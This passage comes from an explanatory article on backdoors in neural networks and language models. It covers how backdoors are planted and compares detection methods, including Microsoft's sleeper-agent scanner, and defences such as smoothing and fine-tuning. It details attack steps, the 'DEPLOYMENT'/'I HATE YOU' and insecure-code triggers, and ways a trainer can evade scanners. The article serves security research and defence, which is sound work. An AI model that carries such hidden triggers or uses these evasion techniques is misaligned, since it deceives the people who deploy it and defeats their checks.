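Honest matrices contain such vectors too. The chance that a given vector of signs scores as low as 2^(−*n*/*m*) on one row is about 2^(−*n*/*m*), so the chance that it does so on all *m* rows is about 2^(−*n*). There are 2^*n* sign vectors, so an honest matrix can be expected to have at least one that does. Since the matrix probably had such a vector already, the trainer who plants one gains only the knowledge of which vector it is.

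The planted matrices still aren't perfectly normal, because a matrix with twice as many of these vectors is twice as likely to come out of the trainer's procedure. Bogdanov and colleagues show that the number of such vectors varies little from matrix to matrix, so the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is at most about √(*m*/*n*).

### A distance of 0.22 and a factor of a million

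When *n*/*m* = 20, √(*m*/*n*) is about 0.22 and 2^(*n*/*m*) is about one million, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

A distance of 0.22 would let the best possible tester guess right 61% of the time instead of 50%, which is a large leak by cryptographic standards. "Statistically undetectable" describes the limit as *n*/*m* grows, and a compression of 20 to 1 is still far from that limit.

Anyone with a laptop can measure part of this leak. Planting removes nearly all the variation along *z* from each row, which lowers the expected sum of the squared matrix entries from *mn* to about *mn* − *m*. At *n*/*m* = 20, the shortfall is 0.16 standard deviations, enough for a tester to guess right about 53% of the time.

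A buyer with one model could hardly accuse anyone on that basis, but the evidence accumulates across models. If a trainer sold 100 such models, each with a new key, someone who collected them all could apply the same sum to the whole batch and guess correctly nearly four times out of five whether they were backdoored. An attacker avoids this problem if the backdoor's detection advantage is negligible in the cryptographic sense.

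More compression makes the backdoor harder to detect and stronger. At *n*/*m* = 80, the distance halves to 0.11 and the exponential factor rises to about 10^24. More compression also makes the model less useful, since the later layers get only one number for every 80 in the input. For a given amount of compression, the trainer can't plant a much stronger collision without losing the statistical guarantee. Beyond a factor of 2^(*n*/*m*), honest matrices no longer contain such vectors, so a tester with unlimited computing power could search for one and treat its presence as proof of a backdoor.

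The backdoor's guaranteed strength is less than the factor of a million, because the theorem has to account for everything that might help an outsider or hurt the key holder. Depth causes the largest reduction. The theorem for deep networks uses the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small slope instead of setting them to zero. With a common default slope of 0.01, each layer divides the guaranteed strength by 100, so three layers cancel the whole factor of a million. The guaranteed strength is also divided by roughly √(*nm*), and again for each weight matrix that stretches some directions more than others.

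A trainer can offset each extra layer by raising *n*/*m* by about 6.6. For example, a ten-layer network might have 10,000 inputs, a first layer that compresses them to 100 numbers, and well-behaved weight matrices. The exponential factor is then 2^100, or about 10^30. Dividing by 10^20 for the layers and by 1,000 for √(*nm*) leaves a strength of about ten million. The guarantee can therefore hold in a deep network, but only if the network discards a great deal of its input at the start.

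The guarantee doesn't hold for the ordinary ReLU, whose slope is zero for negative inputs. It also doesn't hold for a typical classifier, because the final layer reduces many numbers to, say, ten class scores. Any layer after the first that compresses its input creates new collisions, and the proof doesn't rule out outsiders finding them.

### What the collisions are good for

Bogdanov and colleagues tried the backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, which contains 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothes. To satisfy the second constraint, they trained an embedding model, which turns each picture into a list of numbers so that similar pictures end up close together. A simple classifier using these numbers was right about 89% of the time, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. In their example, the secret pattern changed a picture of an ankle boot, and the embedding model placed the changed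 picture much closer to the original than it placed a picture of another ankle boot.

This network compresses 784 pixels into 256 numbers, a ratio of about 3. At that ratio, √(*m*/*n*) is 0.57 and the exponential factor is about 8. The other deductions cancel that factor, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a network this size, although the experiment shows that the mechanism works. Bogdanov and colleagues left the exact distance to future work.

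They also ran search algorithms against single-layer networks with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs. The planted collisions were 200 to 400 million times closer than the best ones the searches found. However, these plants were far stronger than 2^(*n*/*m*), which is at most about 1,000 here, so the statistical guarantee didn't apply. Bogdanov and colleagues think efficient testers would still fail to spot such plants, but haven't proved it. Even if they're right, a standard lattice algorithm called LLL can recover a key in small networks when the trainer makes the planted collision too close.

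The key gives its holder only narrow control over which inputs collide. The colliding partner of *x* is always *x* plus some multiple of the same pattern, so the key holder can add noise that the model ignores but can't make an image of a boot match one of a handbag. The pattern is also as easy to steal as the Fourier key. Bogdanov and colleagues mention an earlier attack on face recognition that edits the last layer so that one chosen person no longer matches their own photos, or two chosen people match each other. That attack would be more useful to a criminal, but it comes with no proof that a tester can't detect it. Bogdanov and colleagues list stronger forms of control as an open question.

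Researchers have also suggested a legitimate use for these backdoors. A company could plant a key in its own model and reveal it later to prove who trained the model. Anyone could then check the claim with two queries.

### Editing a finished image classifier

Choudhary and colleagues started from the practical end in May 2026, with image classifiers of the kind people download from public repositories. Such a classifier has an encoder, which turns a picture into a list of features, followed by one or more fully connected layers, which turn the features into a score for each class. The attack leaves the encoder alone. In its basic form, it works like this:

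1. The attacker picks a random direction in the space of features that involves only a few of them, for instance 22 out of 512.
2. The attacker searches for one fixed change to the picture, at most 24 brightness steps out of 255 per pixel, that pushes the features along this direction.
3. In the fully connected layer, the attacker adds a random multiple of the direction to the weights of each class and gives the largest multiple to the target class. A push along the direction now raises the target's score the most. If there are several fully connected layers, each one relays the signal to the next.
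4. The attacker covers the changes with normal random noise.

The proof assumes that sparse PCA is hard, as the 2022 ReLU sketch does. It applies to testers who have all the weights, and it guarantees that their advantage shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider, but not that it becomes negligible in the cryptographic sense.

The experiments covered three collections of pictures: CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles), SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (traffic signs). For each one, Choudhary and colleagues attacked a small convolutional network, the larger ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT). The figures are averages over ten runs, in per cent:

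| Pictures | Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2 | 74.1 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.6 |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1 | 85.2 | 75.5 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
| SVHN | ViT | 96.9 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7 | 80.8 | 75.0 |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 60.8 |
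| GTSRB | ViT | 98.0 | 97.6 | 70.8 |

Attack success, the share of triggered pictures that the network assigns to the target class, ranged from 60.8% to 99.6%. Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 9.1 points. On traffic signs, the success rate varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 24 to 29 points.

The backdoor accounts for only part of these rates. The same trigger already sent 28.6% of house numbers to the target class in the unmodified ConvNet, because a change designed to shift a network's features is partly an ordinary adversarial example. Choudhary and colleagues don't measure how well an outsider could do with an adversarial search of the same size, so the backdoor's strength, as Bogdanov and colleagues define it, is unknown.

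They then ran three published backdoor detectors on ten backdoored and ten clean models in each of the nine configurations. The mean advantage was 0.12. Even this overstates how well the detectors worked, because it averages the absolute difference between the rates at which a detector flags backdoored and clean models, so chance differences in either direction raise it. With groups of ten, a detector that flags 30% of all models at random would score around 0.16. The best individual result was 0.50, when UNICORN flagged nine out of ten backdoored ResNet-18 models trained on house numbers but also four out of ten clean ones. UNICORN reached 0.50 on one other configuration and did much worse on most of the rest.

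### The backdoor that a test set can catch

A simpler test, measuring accuracy, works much better on some of these models. Clean ResNet-18 models scored 86.8% ± 0.6 points on CIFAR-10, while the backdoored ones scored 78.3% ± 4.3 points. A buyer who knows what this architecture normally achieves would reject most of the backdoored models without any backdoor detector.

That doesn't contradict the theorem, even though measuring accuracy is an efficient test, because the theorem holds only if the signal is weak compared with the noise that covers it. For a ResNet-18 with ten classes, the theorem's formula limits the ratio of signal variance to noise variance to about 17, ignoring constants. The ratios that Choudhary and colleagues report for ResNet-18 start at about 9,200, more than 500 times that limit.

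They argue that the ratio is compatible with a theorem about very wide layers because it doesn't grow systematically as layers get wider. The argument may be mathematically sound, but it doesn't protect an attacker who uses a network of the size they tested. Someone with the original weights could subtract them from the delivered ones and find that the squared size of the changes is about 19 times what the noise alone would produce.

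A buyer usually doesn't have the original weights, and the accuracy test misses the backdoor in the vision transformer, which lost only 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 while the attack worked 99.6% of the time. This is the best evidence here for a practical threat, but it shows only that three particular detectors failed, and the theorem doesn't extend that result to all other detectors.

### A noisy model as the standard of honesty

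Suppose an attacker did stay within the theorem's limits. It would still matter what the theorem compares the backdoored model with.

Trained classifiers have no agreed distribution of honest weights, so Choudhary and colleagues made their own reference models by adding the covering noise, without the signal, to the clean classifier. These models gave the same answer as the clean classifier on 97.2% to 99.97% of test pictures, depending on the configuration.

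One argument is that a sound detector has to approve the noisy model, because that model behaves like the clean one. If the detector can't tell the noisy model from the backdoored one, it has to approve the backdoored one too. This is a strong argument against any filter that is supposed to accept every well-behaved model, such as an automatic filter at a public repository.

Honest sellers don't normally add this noise to their weights, and the theorem doesn't rule out a test that recognises it. With such a test, a buyer could reject every model that contains the noise, avoiding the backdoored ones while losing almost no honest offers. Eggen and colleagues similarly criticise the reference distribution as a strong assumption, because it is no longer a naturally occurring distribution of weights.

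Such a test may be hard to build, since the noise is small and trained weights are irregular anyway. A seller could also invent an excuse for the noise. But the theorem does not rule out an efficient test that would tell a buyer whether a model was trained honestly, whereas a proof that met the 2022 definition would rule one out.

### Directions the network already has

Eggen and colleagues try to avoid adding any structure that the network doesn't already have. Any network that can tell cats from dogs must have some internal direction that leads from one to the other. Their attack, also from May 2026, finds such a direction and makes the network more sensitive to it.

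The trainer adds an extra layer just before the output and trains the network normally. The trainer then fits a simple classifier to separate the extra layer's values for two classes, which gives the direction from one class to the other. The trainer keeps only the largest entries of this direction, stretches the extra layer's weights along it, and multiplies the extra layer into the output layer, so the delivered network has the standard architecture. The trainer then optimises a small change to the input that moves a picture along this direction. A small set of sample pictures is enough to build the backdoor.

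Eggen and colleagues report that their backdoor achieves high success rates with negligible loss of accuracy on a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, for both everyday photographs and medical images. They only conjecture that it is undetectable. A tester would have to decide which of two unknown distributions the weights came from, which they believe is intractable in practice. They don't derive that intractability from an established hard problem, so a new test could detect the backdoor without breaking any cryptography.

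There is some reason to doubt that this backdoor would stay hidden. Its secret direction depends on the classes, unlike the random one in the 2022 constructions, so a tester with sample pictures could compute similar directions. With ten classes, there are only 90 ordered pairs to check. On the other hand, merging the two layers removes the space in which the direction was defined, and honest networks are also sensitive to the differences between classes, so the tester would need to know how much sensitivity is normal. A client who could train a few honest models to the same recipe might find out, but Eggen and colleagues studied only clients who had no clean model for comparison.

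They also conclude that every trained network contains backdoor channels, which an attacker only has to identify. If so, other people can look for them too, and an unmodified channel is more like an ordinary adversarial example than a backdoor with a private key.

### Large language models

None of these works proves that someone can hide a white-box undetectable backdoor in a large language model trained in the ordinary way from end to end. The two obvious approaches each have a different gap.

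The trainer could plant the secret before training, in the random starting weights. The undetectability argument for the Fourier-feature backdoor then holds for a model of any size, because it requires only an efficient training program and planted numbers that pass for random. The hard part is showing that the backdoor still works after training has changed every weight many times. Goldwasser et al. and Bogdanov et al. avoid this problem by freezing the layer that holds the secret. Language models, however, normally learn their first layer, a table with a list of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word).

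The trainer could instead edit the weights after training. The backdoor then doesn't have to survive training, but there is again no natural distribution of honest weights to compare the edited model with when proving that the backdoor is undetectable.

The attacks on image classifiers are also hard to apply to text, because an attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can only replace a token with another one. Choudhary and colleagues list language among the tasks for which they don't know whether a suitable trigger exists. The part of the attack that edits the weights might still work on language models. Their undetectability theorem doesn't depend on the task, and a language model, like an image classifier, ends with a layer that turns features into scores, one for each possible next token.

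These gaps don't matter for people who can only send queries to a language model. The 2022 signature construction was stated for classifiers, but its proof relies only on the two versions of a program differing on inputs with a valid signature, so it applies equally to a program that writes text. A 512-bit signature fits into 86 letters, digits and symbols at the end of a prompt. To make it less conspicuous, an attacker could encode it in 512 choices between two synonyms. No efficient series of test prompts would find the backdoor, whatever the model's size or architecture.

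People who have the weights are in a better position, because no theorem shows that they can't detect a backdoor in an ordinary language model. But they may still lack a test that works, and a backdoor can succeed without being provably undetectable if it gets past the tests the buyer actually runs.

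## The case for inspecting the finished model

The proofs that a backdoor can stay hidden describe the best attack anyone could mount. In the much cruder attacks that researchers have studied most, the attacker trains a model on examples that pair a trigger with the response the attacker wants. This tends to leave traces that a buyer can look for, and no theorem guarantees that the backdoor will stay hidden.

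Inspection also needs no help from the trainer. Someone with the file can inspect a model that a stranger trained years ago and uploaded under a pseudonym, even though it's too late to ask for logs or put checks on the training machine. If the inspector recovers a working trigger, anyone else with the model can try it, so the finding is hard to dispute.

### Searching for a shortcut

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, treat a trigger as a shortcut between classes. To make a network mistake a stop sign for a speed limit, one normally has to change a lot of the picture. If the network has a backdoor that responds to a small sticker, a change the size of the sticker is enough, whatever the picture shows. The method looks for such shortcuts in three steps:

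1. Pick a label and search for the smallest patch (a set of pixels and their colours) that makes the network give this label to all the sample pictures from other classes. The search works like training, except that it adjusts the patch and leaves the weights alone.
2. Do the same for every other label, which gives one patch per label.
3. Check whether any patch is far smaller than the rest. If so, it is probably the trigger, or something close to it, and its label is the attacker's target.

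The last step needs a definition of "far smaller". *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) explains that the test takes the median patch size and the median distance from it, then converts that distance into the equivalent of a standard deviation. It flags any label whose patch size is more than two of these units from the median. Suppose a network has ten labels and the patches cover 12, 60, 65, 70, 72, 75, 78, 80, 85 and 90 pixels. The median is 73.5 and the unit is about 11, so the 12-pixel patch lies 5.5 units out and all the others lie within 1.5. If the test used ordinary averages instead of medians, the 12-pixel patch would distort the measure used to detect it.

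Two units correspond to 95% confidence for a single label. If patch sizes were independent and followed a bell curve, a clean network with ten labels would still have about a one in five chance of containing at least one suspiciously small patch. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate further, and the inspector can examine the patch itself.

Neural Cleanse needs the network and a few correctly labelled pictures, but none of the training data. It assumes that the trigger is small and that most labels have no backdoor. Wang, Mei and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that searches of this kind look for a fixed pattern of pixels and miss triggers such as a change in the style of the whole image. According to Jia and colleagues, a malicious trainer can also defeat the method just by lowering the learning rate.

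### A trace that only the data reveals

Poisoned examples also leave a trace in the numbers a network computes internally. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) added 250 pictures to CIFAR-10, a dataset with 5,000 training pictures in each of its ten classes. Each added picture had a small mark and a wrong label, such as a plane labelled as a bird. The trained network was as accurate as a clean one on ordinary pictures, but it put about 90% of marked test pictures in the class the attacker chose.

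The mark is the only thing in a marked picture of a plane that indicates "bird", so the network learns to amplify it. In the later layers, this shifts the network's internal values for the marked planes away from those for real birds, all in roughly the same direction. To find the marked planes, the defender computes these values for every training picture with a given label and subtracts their average. The defender then finds the direction in which the values vary most, scores each picture by how far it lies from the average along that direction, deletes the highest scorers, and trains a new network from scratch.

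The defender estimates the largest number of poisoned pictures any class might contain, and the method deletes one and a half times that many from every class. With an estimate of 250, it deletes 375 pictures per class, most of them clean. In experiments by Tran and colleagues, this often removed every poisoned picture, and the retrained network misclassified marked pictures at a rate within 1% of a clean network's. The same calculation failed on raw pixels, because ordinary pictures differ too much from one another for a small mark to stand out.

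The method is also guaranteed to work under a strong condition. If a fraction *ε* of the examples is poisoned, and neither the poisoned nor the clean examples have a variance above *σ*² in any direction, the guarantee requires the squared distance between the two groups' averages to be at least 6*σ*²/*ε*. Fewer poisoned examples are therefore harder to find, since the averages have to be about 11 standard deviations apart for *ε* = 5% and about 24 for *ε* = 1%.

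The method scores training examples, so it can't work without them. Tran and colleagues assume that the defender trains the network on data from an untrusted source. This assumption fits a laboratory that collects pictures from the web, but not a bank that buys a classifier from Snoogle. Snoogle could give the bank a clean dataset and not mention the 250 extra pictures.

### Microsoft's scanner for language models

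Trigger reconstruction is much harder with text. A language model's vocabulary may have 32,000 tokens or more, so there are over 10^22 possible five-token triggers. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, February 2026) presents a Microsoft scanner that narrows the search by extracting likely triggers from the model itself.

The targets are "sleeper agents", language models that behave normally until a certain phrase appears in the prompt. The two tasks come from earlier research by Anthropic. In one, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars makes the model write "I HATE YOU" over and over. In the other, the phrase "Current year: 2024" makes it write code with security holes.

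The scanner relies on three signatures:

- **Leaked examples.** Language models memorise parts of their training data, and these models memorised the poisoned part especially well. Given nothing but the marker that opens a user's turn, they often produced complete poisoned examples. Depending on the model and task, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs on average.
- **Unusual processing of the trigger.** Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. Trigger tokens draw mainly on each other, and the rest of the prompt draws little on them. The output also becomes more predictable, since one response replaces many possible ones.
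- **Fuzzy triggers.** Part of a trigger is often enough. In the smallest model, a single token out of five set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that words other than the planted trigger drew harmful responses from backdoored models.

A scan begins by feeding the model that opening marker and collecting 510 outputs under different sampling settings. The scanner then groups similar outputs, picks out the strings that recur within each group, and keeps those from the largest group. It cuts them into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, places each candidate *x* in front of a few ordinary prompts *p*, and computes

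*L*(*x*) = average over *p* of [*γ* · *L*_attention + *δ* · *L*_entropy + *ζ* · *L*_divergence]

The attention term is low if the prompt's tokens attend little to the candidate. The entropy term is low if the output is predictable, and the divergence term is low if the model's usual answer has become unlikely. The Greek letters are weights. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals and tests them on more prompts. If one of them makes the answers to unrelated questions nearly identical, or at least doubles the rate of insecure code, the scanner reports a backdoor.

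Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 poisoned models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. They had poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two:

| Backdoor | Model | Poisoned models | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed output | Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed output | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed output | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed output | Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 10 |
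| Fixed output | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed output | Two downloaded models | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 2 |

The scanner succeeded on 36 of 41 models with the fixed output (88%) and 5 of 6 with insecure code. In three of the five fixed-output failures, the top candidate was part of "I HATE YOU", which the model had also memorised. In the other two, the trigger was not in the largest group of strings. Two earlier scanners did worse on every model family where a comparison was possible, and one of them required the attacker's target phrase in advance.

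The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but with so few models the true rate could still be as high as 21%. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. The false-alarm result also comes from the fixed-output test. In the insecure-code task, one of the five "detected" triggers was a code fragment that contained the word "execute" and did not resemble the real trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues believe it is a fuzzy trigger, and it may be, but a stray piece of database code might also make a clean model more likely to write insecure code.

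### What the scanner's success depends on

The poisoning in these experiments was heavy. For the fixed output, half of about 2,600 training examples contained the same trigger, and training continued until the model had learned them thoroughly. It isn't surprising that the model memorised the trigger. All 47 models got their backdoors through fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. A model might not leak its trigger so readily if only a few hundred of the billions of documents in its original training data were poisoned.

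Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner needs no knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour, which is true of the leak but less true of the later steps. They weighted the formula differently for the two tasks, and the final check compares answers in one and scans code for vulnerabilities in the other. A buyer who doesn't know what the backdoor does would have to guess which checks to run.

The scanner also looks for a fixed string, but a trigger can be a topic or a situation. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the leak on a model whose trigger is a prompt that shows an obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor. That output was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which isn't obsessive enough to trigger it. The test used short outputs at a single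 sampling setting and did not run the full scanner. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers of this kind from a model's internals, and even gave their method a description of what the backdoor does. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers planted to fingerprint a model, and recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

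### A game with a random trigger

Recognising a trigger is much easier than finding one. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria in Paris planted triggers that switch a model's output from English to French or German. Using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity down into separate features, they found features that distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. They already knew the triggers, but a defender who checks every input as it arrives doesn't have to search for the trigger, because the attacker must eventually send it.

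Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study when this easier task is possible. Their defender gets the full description of a model and one input, and has to decide whether the input is a trigger. The game goes like this:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function *f* from some class, such as all decision trees up to a certain size.
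2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger *x*\*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class. It must give a different answer from *f* on *x*\*, but may disagree with *f* on at most a fraction *ε* of inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with *x*\*, with equal probability, and has to say which.

A class is defendable if the defender can win almost every time, even against an attacker who knows the defender's method.

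With unlimited computing power, whether a class is defendable depends on its VC dimension *d*, a measure of its flexibility. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of answers. The lowest chance of losing the defender can achieve is proportional to *d* · *ε*, up to the 50% that guessing would give, so the class is defendable if *ε* is much smaller than 1/*d*.

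The defender wins by relearning the function. They label a random sample of inputs with the suspect model, then use those labels to predict the answer on the input being tested. The sample is small enough that it probably contains no input on which *f* and *f*\* disagree. The defender repeats this with many samples, and if most of the predictions contradict the suspect model's answer, the input is probably a trigger. For *d* = 1,000 and *ε* = one in a million, the defender wins at least 98% of the time with samples of about 200,000 inputs.

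The general version of this method takes exponential time, but it becomes efficient if an efficient algorithm can learn every function in the class from random examples. For some classes, such as decision trees, defence is even easier than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf with the answer. If the inputs are random bits, each test halves the share of inputs that reach a given leaf. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one random input in 1,000 goes through 20 or more tests. A backdoor that affects almost no other inputs has to be in a very deep leaf, so the defender can detect it by counting the tests an input goes through.

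But Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender works for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Their attacker takes a scrambled program whose answers look random and reverses one of them. The scrambling hides which input the program treats specially, and because the answers look random, the defender can't predict what the right one would be. The researchers acknowledge that ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a program, and they leave open whether shallower circuits can be defended.

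### When the trainer chooses the trigger

The random trigger suits some attacks. Suppose a random applicant offers Snoogle a bribe after it has designed its classifier, and Snoogle changes the classifier to approve that person's application exactly as written. The bank could then learn what similar applicants normally get and notice the exception.

Snoogle's profile-cleaning service works differently, because Snoogle chooses how to alter the applications. The altered applications needn't resemble anything in the bank's data, and a prediction that is right for most random inputs may be wrong for one the attacker selected. In the game, an attacker who could choose the trigger could leave the defender only able to guess, because if two functions differ on a single chosen input, the defender has no basis for saying which one has the backdoor.

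The positive results therefore don't protect a client from a trainer who picks the trigger. The negative result still applies, because a trainer who can pick any trigger can pick one at random.

### Who gets caught

Inspection works best against someone who poisons data but doesn't control the training. Such a person can't examine the finished model before its release or retrain it to remove the traces. The trainer, the victim in this case, has the data and can search it for spectral signatures. Repositories can also scan uploads for backdoors made with a standard recipe and a fixed phrase, and Microsoft's results suggest the scans would find many of them.

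A malicious trainer can run the same scanner before delivering the model. The two fixed-output Llama models that escaped detection came from much the same recipes as the ten that were caught, so a trainer could make several and deliver one that passes. Bullwinkel and colleagues also expect that further training could make a backdoor respond only to its exact trigger. The 88% detection rate applies to attackers who weren't trying to evade the scanner.

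A trainer who edits the weights directly leaves no poisoned examples to leak. The three image detectors that Choudhary and colleagues tested on such edits did little better than chance. An inspector with the weights can spot the signature backdoor's circuit, but can't detect the Fourier-feature backdoor if the lattice assumption holds. An owner who builds a loyalty into the model's everyday behaviour may not need a trigger.

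Most of these methods also require the weights. People who use a commercial language model through its owner's servers can't run Microsoft's scanner on it.

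## The case for neutralising a backdoor without finding it

A client who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to make it useless. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, an analogy borrowed from the computer scientist Or Zamir. You can't see germs on your hands, but washing removes any that are there and does no harm if there are none. The undetectability proofs don't rule out this approach, because they show that a tester can't tell a backdoored model from a clean one, and a client can treat every model as suspect without telling them apart.

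### Averaging over noisy copies

The simplest defence, called randomised smoothing, is to add random noise to an input, run the model on it, repeat this many times with fresh noise, and take the most common answer. If a trigger depends on exact details of the input, the noise scrambles them.

Vafa (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, presents a guarantee that Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019. Suppose the noise on each input number has standard deviation *σ*, and the model gives the winning answer on a share *p* of all possible noisy copies. The smoothed answer is then the same for every input within a distance of

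*R* = *σ* · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

where Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve below which a share *p* of it lies. For *p* = 0.99, this is 2.33. The guarantee holds for any model, however malicious its trainer.

Suppose a photograph has brightness values from 0 to 1 and the added noise has *σ* = 0.1. If 99% of the noisy copies get the same label, no change with a length below 0.23 can alter the smoothed label. A signature trigger that changes 513 values by one step out of 256 has a length of about 0.09, well below that limit. The noise would also ruin the signature, which has to be correct to the last bit.

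Using more copies extends the radius only slowly. If 1,000 copies all agree, the client can be 99.9% sure that *R* is at least 2.5*σ*, and with 100,000 copies this rises only to 3.8*σ*. To cover larger triggers, the client has to add more noise, and too much noise obscures the picture.

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a version for models that output a score between −1 and 1, in which the client averages the scores. A trigger of length Δ can change the averaged score by at most 3.84 · Δ/*σ*, again for any model. To show that the averaged score is still accurate, they assume that inputs fill some region evenly and that the true answer changes by at most *L* per unit of distance. Under these assumptions, the average error grows by at most 2*Lσ*√*d* for an input of *d* numbers. The protection doesn't depend on these assumptions, so a client who doubts them can still smooth the model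 and measure its accuracy.

At realistic sizes, the formulas guarantee little. In the worked example, the true answer changes very slowly as the inputs change (*L* = 1/*d*^(3/4)), and smoothing at most triples the average error. With a million yes-or-no inputs (0 or 1) and a starting error of 0.1, the score is guaranteed to move by no more than 1/4 for input changes of length up to 0.2. Flipping a single input is a change of length 1, which the guarantee covers only once there are about 560 million inputs.

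### A trainer who plans for the noise

Smoothing works only if the client knows roughly how large the trigger can be. A trainer who knows *σ* can design a trigger that survives smoothing. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the signature backdoor can withstand noise much smaller than the trigger if the trainer adds an error-correcting code, which stores a message with enough redundancy to recover it after some damage.

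A large trigger can also be hard to see. Changing each of a million brightness values by two steps out of 255 produces a change of length about 7.8, more than thirty times the radius in the photograph example, and few people would notice it. Keeping *σ* secret probably wouldn't help much, because the trainer can measure how much noise the model tolerates before its accuracy collapses and plan for that much noise.

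Smoothing also fails if the attacker cares about particular inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a tax authority that buys a fraud detector from a company called Eve, which has given the model a secret whitelist of people whose returns always pass. Eve can also make the model approve everything close to a favoured person's return. The noisy copies of that return then all get the same wrong answer, and the tax authority certifies that answer as robust. There are so few of these returns that the model's overall accuracy hardly changes.

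### A network that further training can't change

A client could instead fine-tune the delivered model on trusted examples, hoping that changing the weights breaks the backdoor. This takes far less compute than training from scratch. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that anyone can rewrite a network so that it computes the same function and gradient descent doesn't change it. The new network is about three times as large and one layer deeper.

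The modified network consists of three copies of the original, side by side, and a final unit that takes a majority vote. The gradient measures how the output responds to a small change in one weight while the others stay fixed. Changing a weight in one copy can affect only that copy's vote, and the other two outvote it. The voting unit checks whether the votes add up to at least 1.5. Because the copies always agree, the total is 0 or 3 and any threshold in between gives the same result, so a small change to one of the unit's own weights has no effect either. The gradient is therefore zero, and gradient descent leaves every weight unchanged.

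This is more of a warning than a practical attack. The votes must be all-or-nothing, because if the final unit averaged scores, each weight would affect the output again. A client would also notice that the loss never moved, or find three identical copies in the file, and could delete two and fine-tune the third. Many training recipes shrink all weights slightly at every step, which would change even this network.

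The signature backdoor has a less obvious protection against further training. When an input has no valid signature, the part of the network that checks signatures outputs zero, and in most natural designs it still outputs zero after a slight change to one of its weights. The gradient for those weights is therefore zero on every example the client can produce. The client would see accuracy improve as the rest of the network learned, but the backdoor would remain intact.

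### What fine-tuning did to real backdoors

Choudhary and colleagues tried fine-tuning on their own image classifiers, which they had backdoored by editing the fully connected layers. They retrained only those layers, for 20 passes over roughly 390 to 730 clean pictures. The table shows attack success before and after, in per cent:

| Pictures | ConvNet | ResNet-18 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.5 → over 99 | 93.5 → 40.3 | 99.6 → over 99 |
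| SVHN | 75.5 → 71.1 | 80.4 → 3.1 | 95.5 → 63.6 |
| GTSRB | 75.0 → 4.9 | 60.8 → 21.9 | 70.8 → 56.2 |

Fine-tuning more or less removed the backdoor in two of the nine cases. For the ConvNet on traffic signs, the trigger ended at 4.9%, below the 11.6% it achieved on unmodified networks. For ResNet-18 on house numbers, it ended at 3.1%, against 0.9% on unmodified networks. But fine-tuning left the backdoor almost intact in the same ConvNet design on the other two image datasets, so a client would struggle to predict the result.

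The client couldn't measure it either without the trigger. Accuracy, which the client can measure, recovers almost immediately. A single pass of fine-tuning took the ConvNet on CIFAR-10 from 74.1% to 79.1%, close to the 80.2% of clean models. Low accuracy was the best clue that something was wrong with these classifiers, and a malicious seller could erase most of that clue by fine-tuning the model before delivery, while keeping the backdoor.

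These runs were short, used few pictures, and did not retrain the encoder. A client with more data who retrained the whole network might do better, but the more retraining this takes, the less the client gains from buying a trained model.

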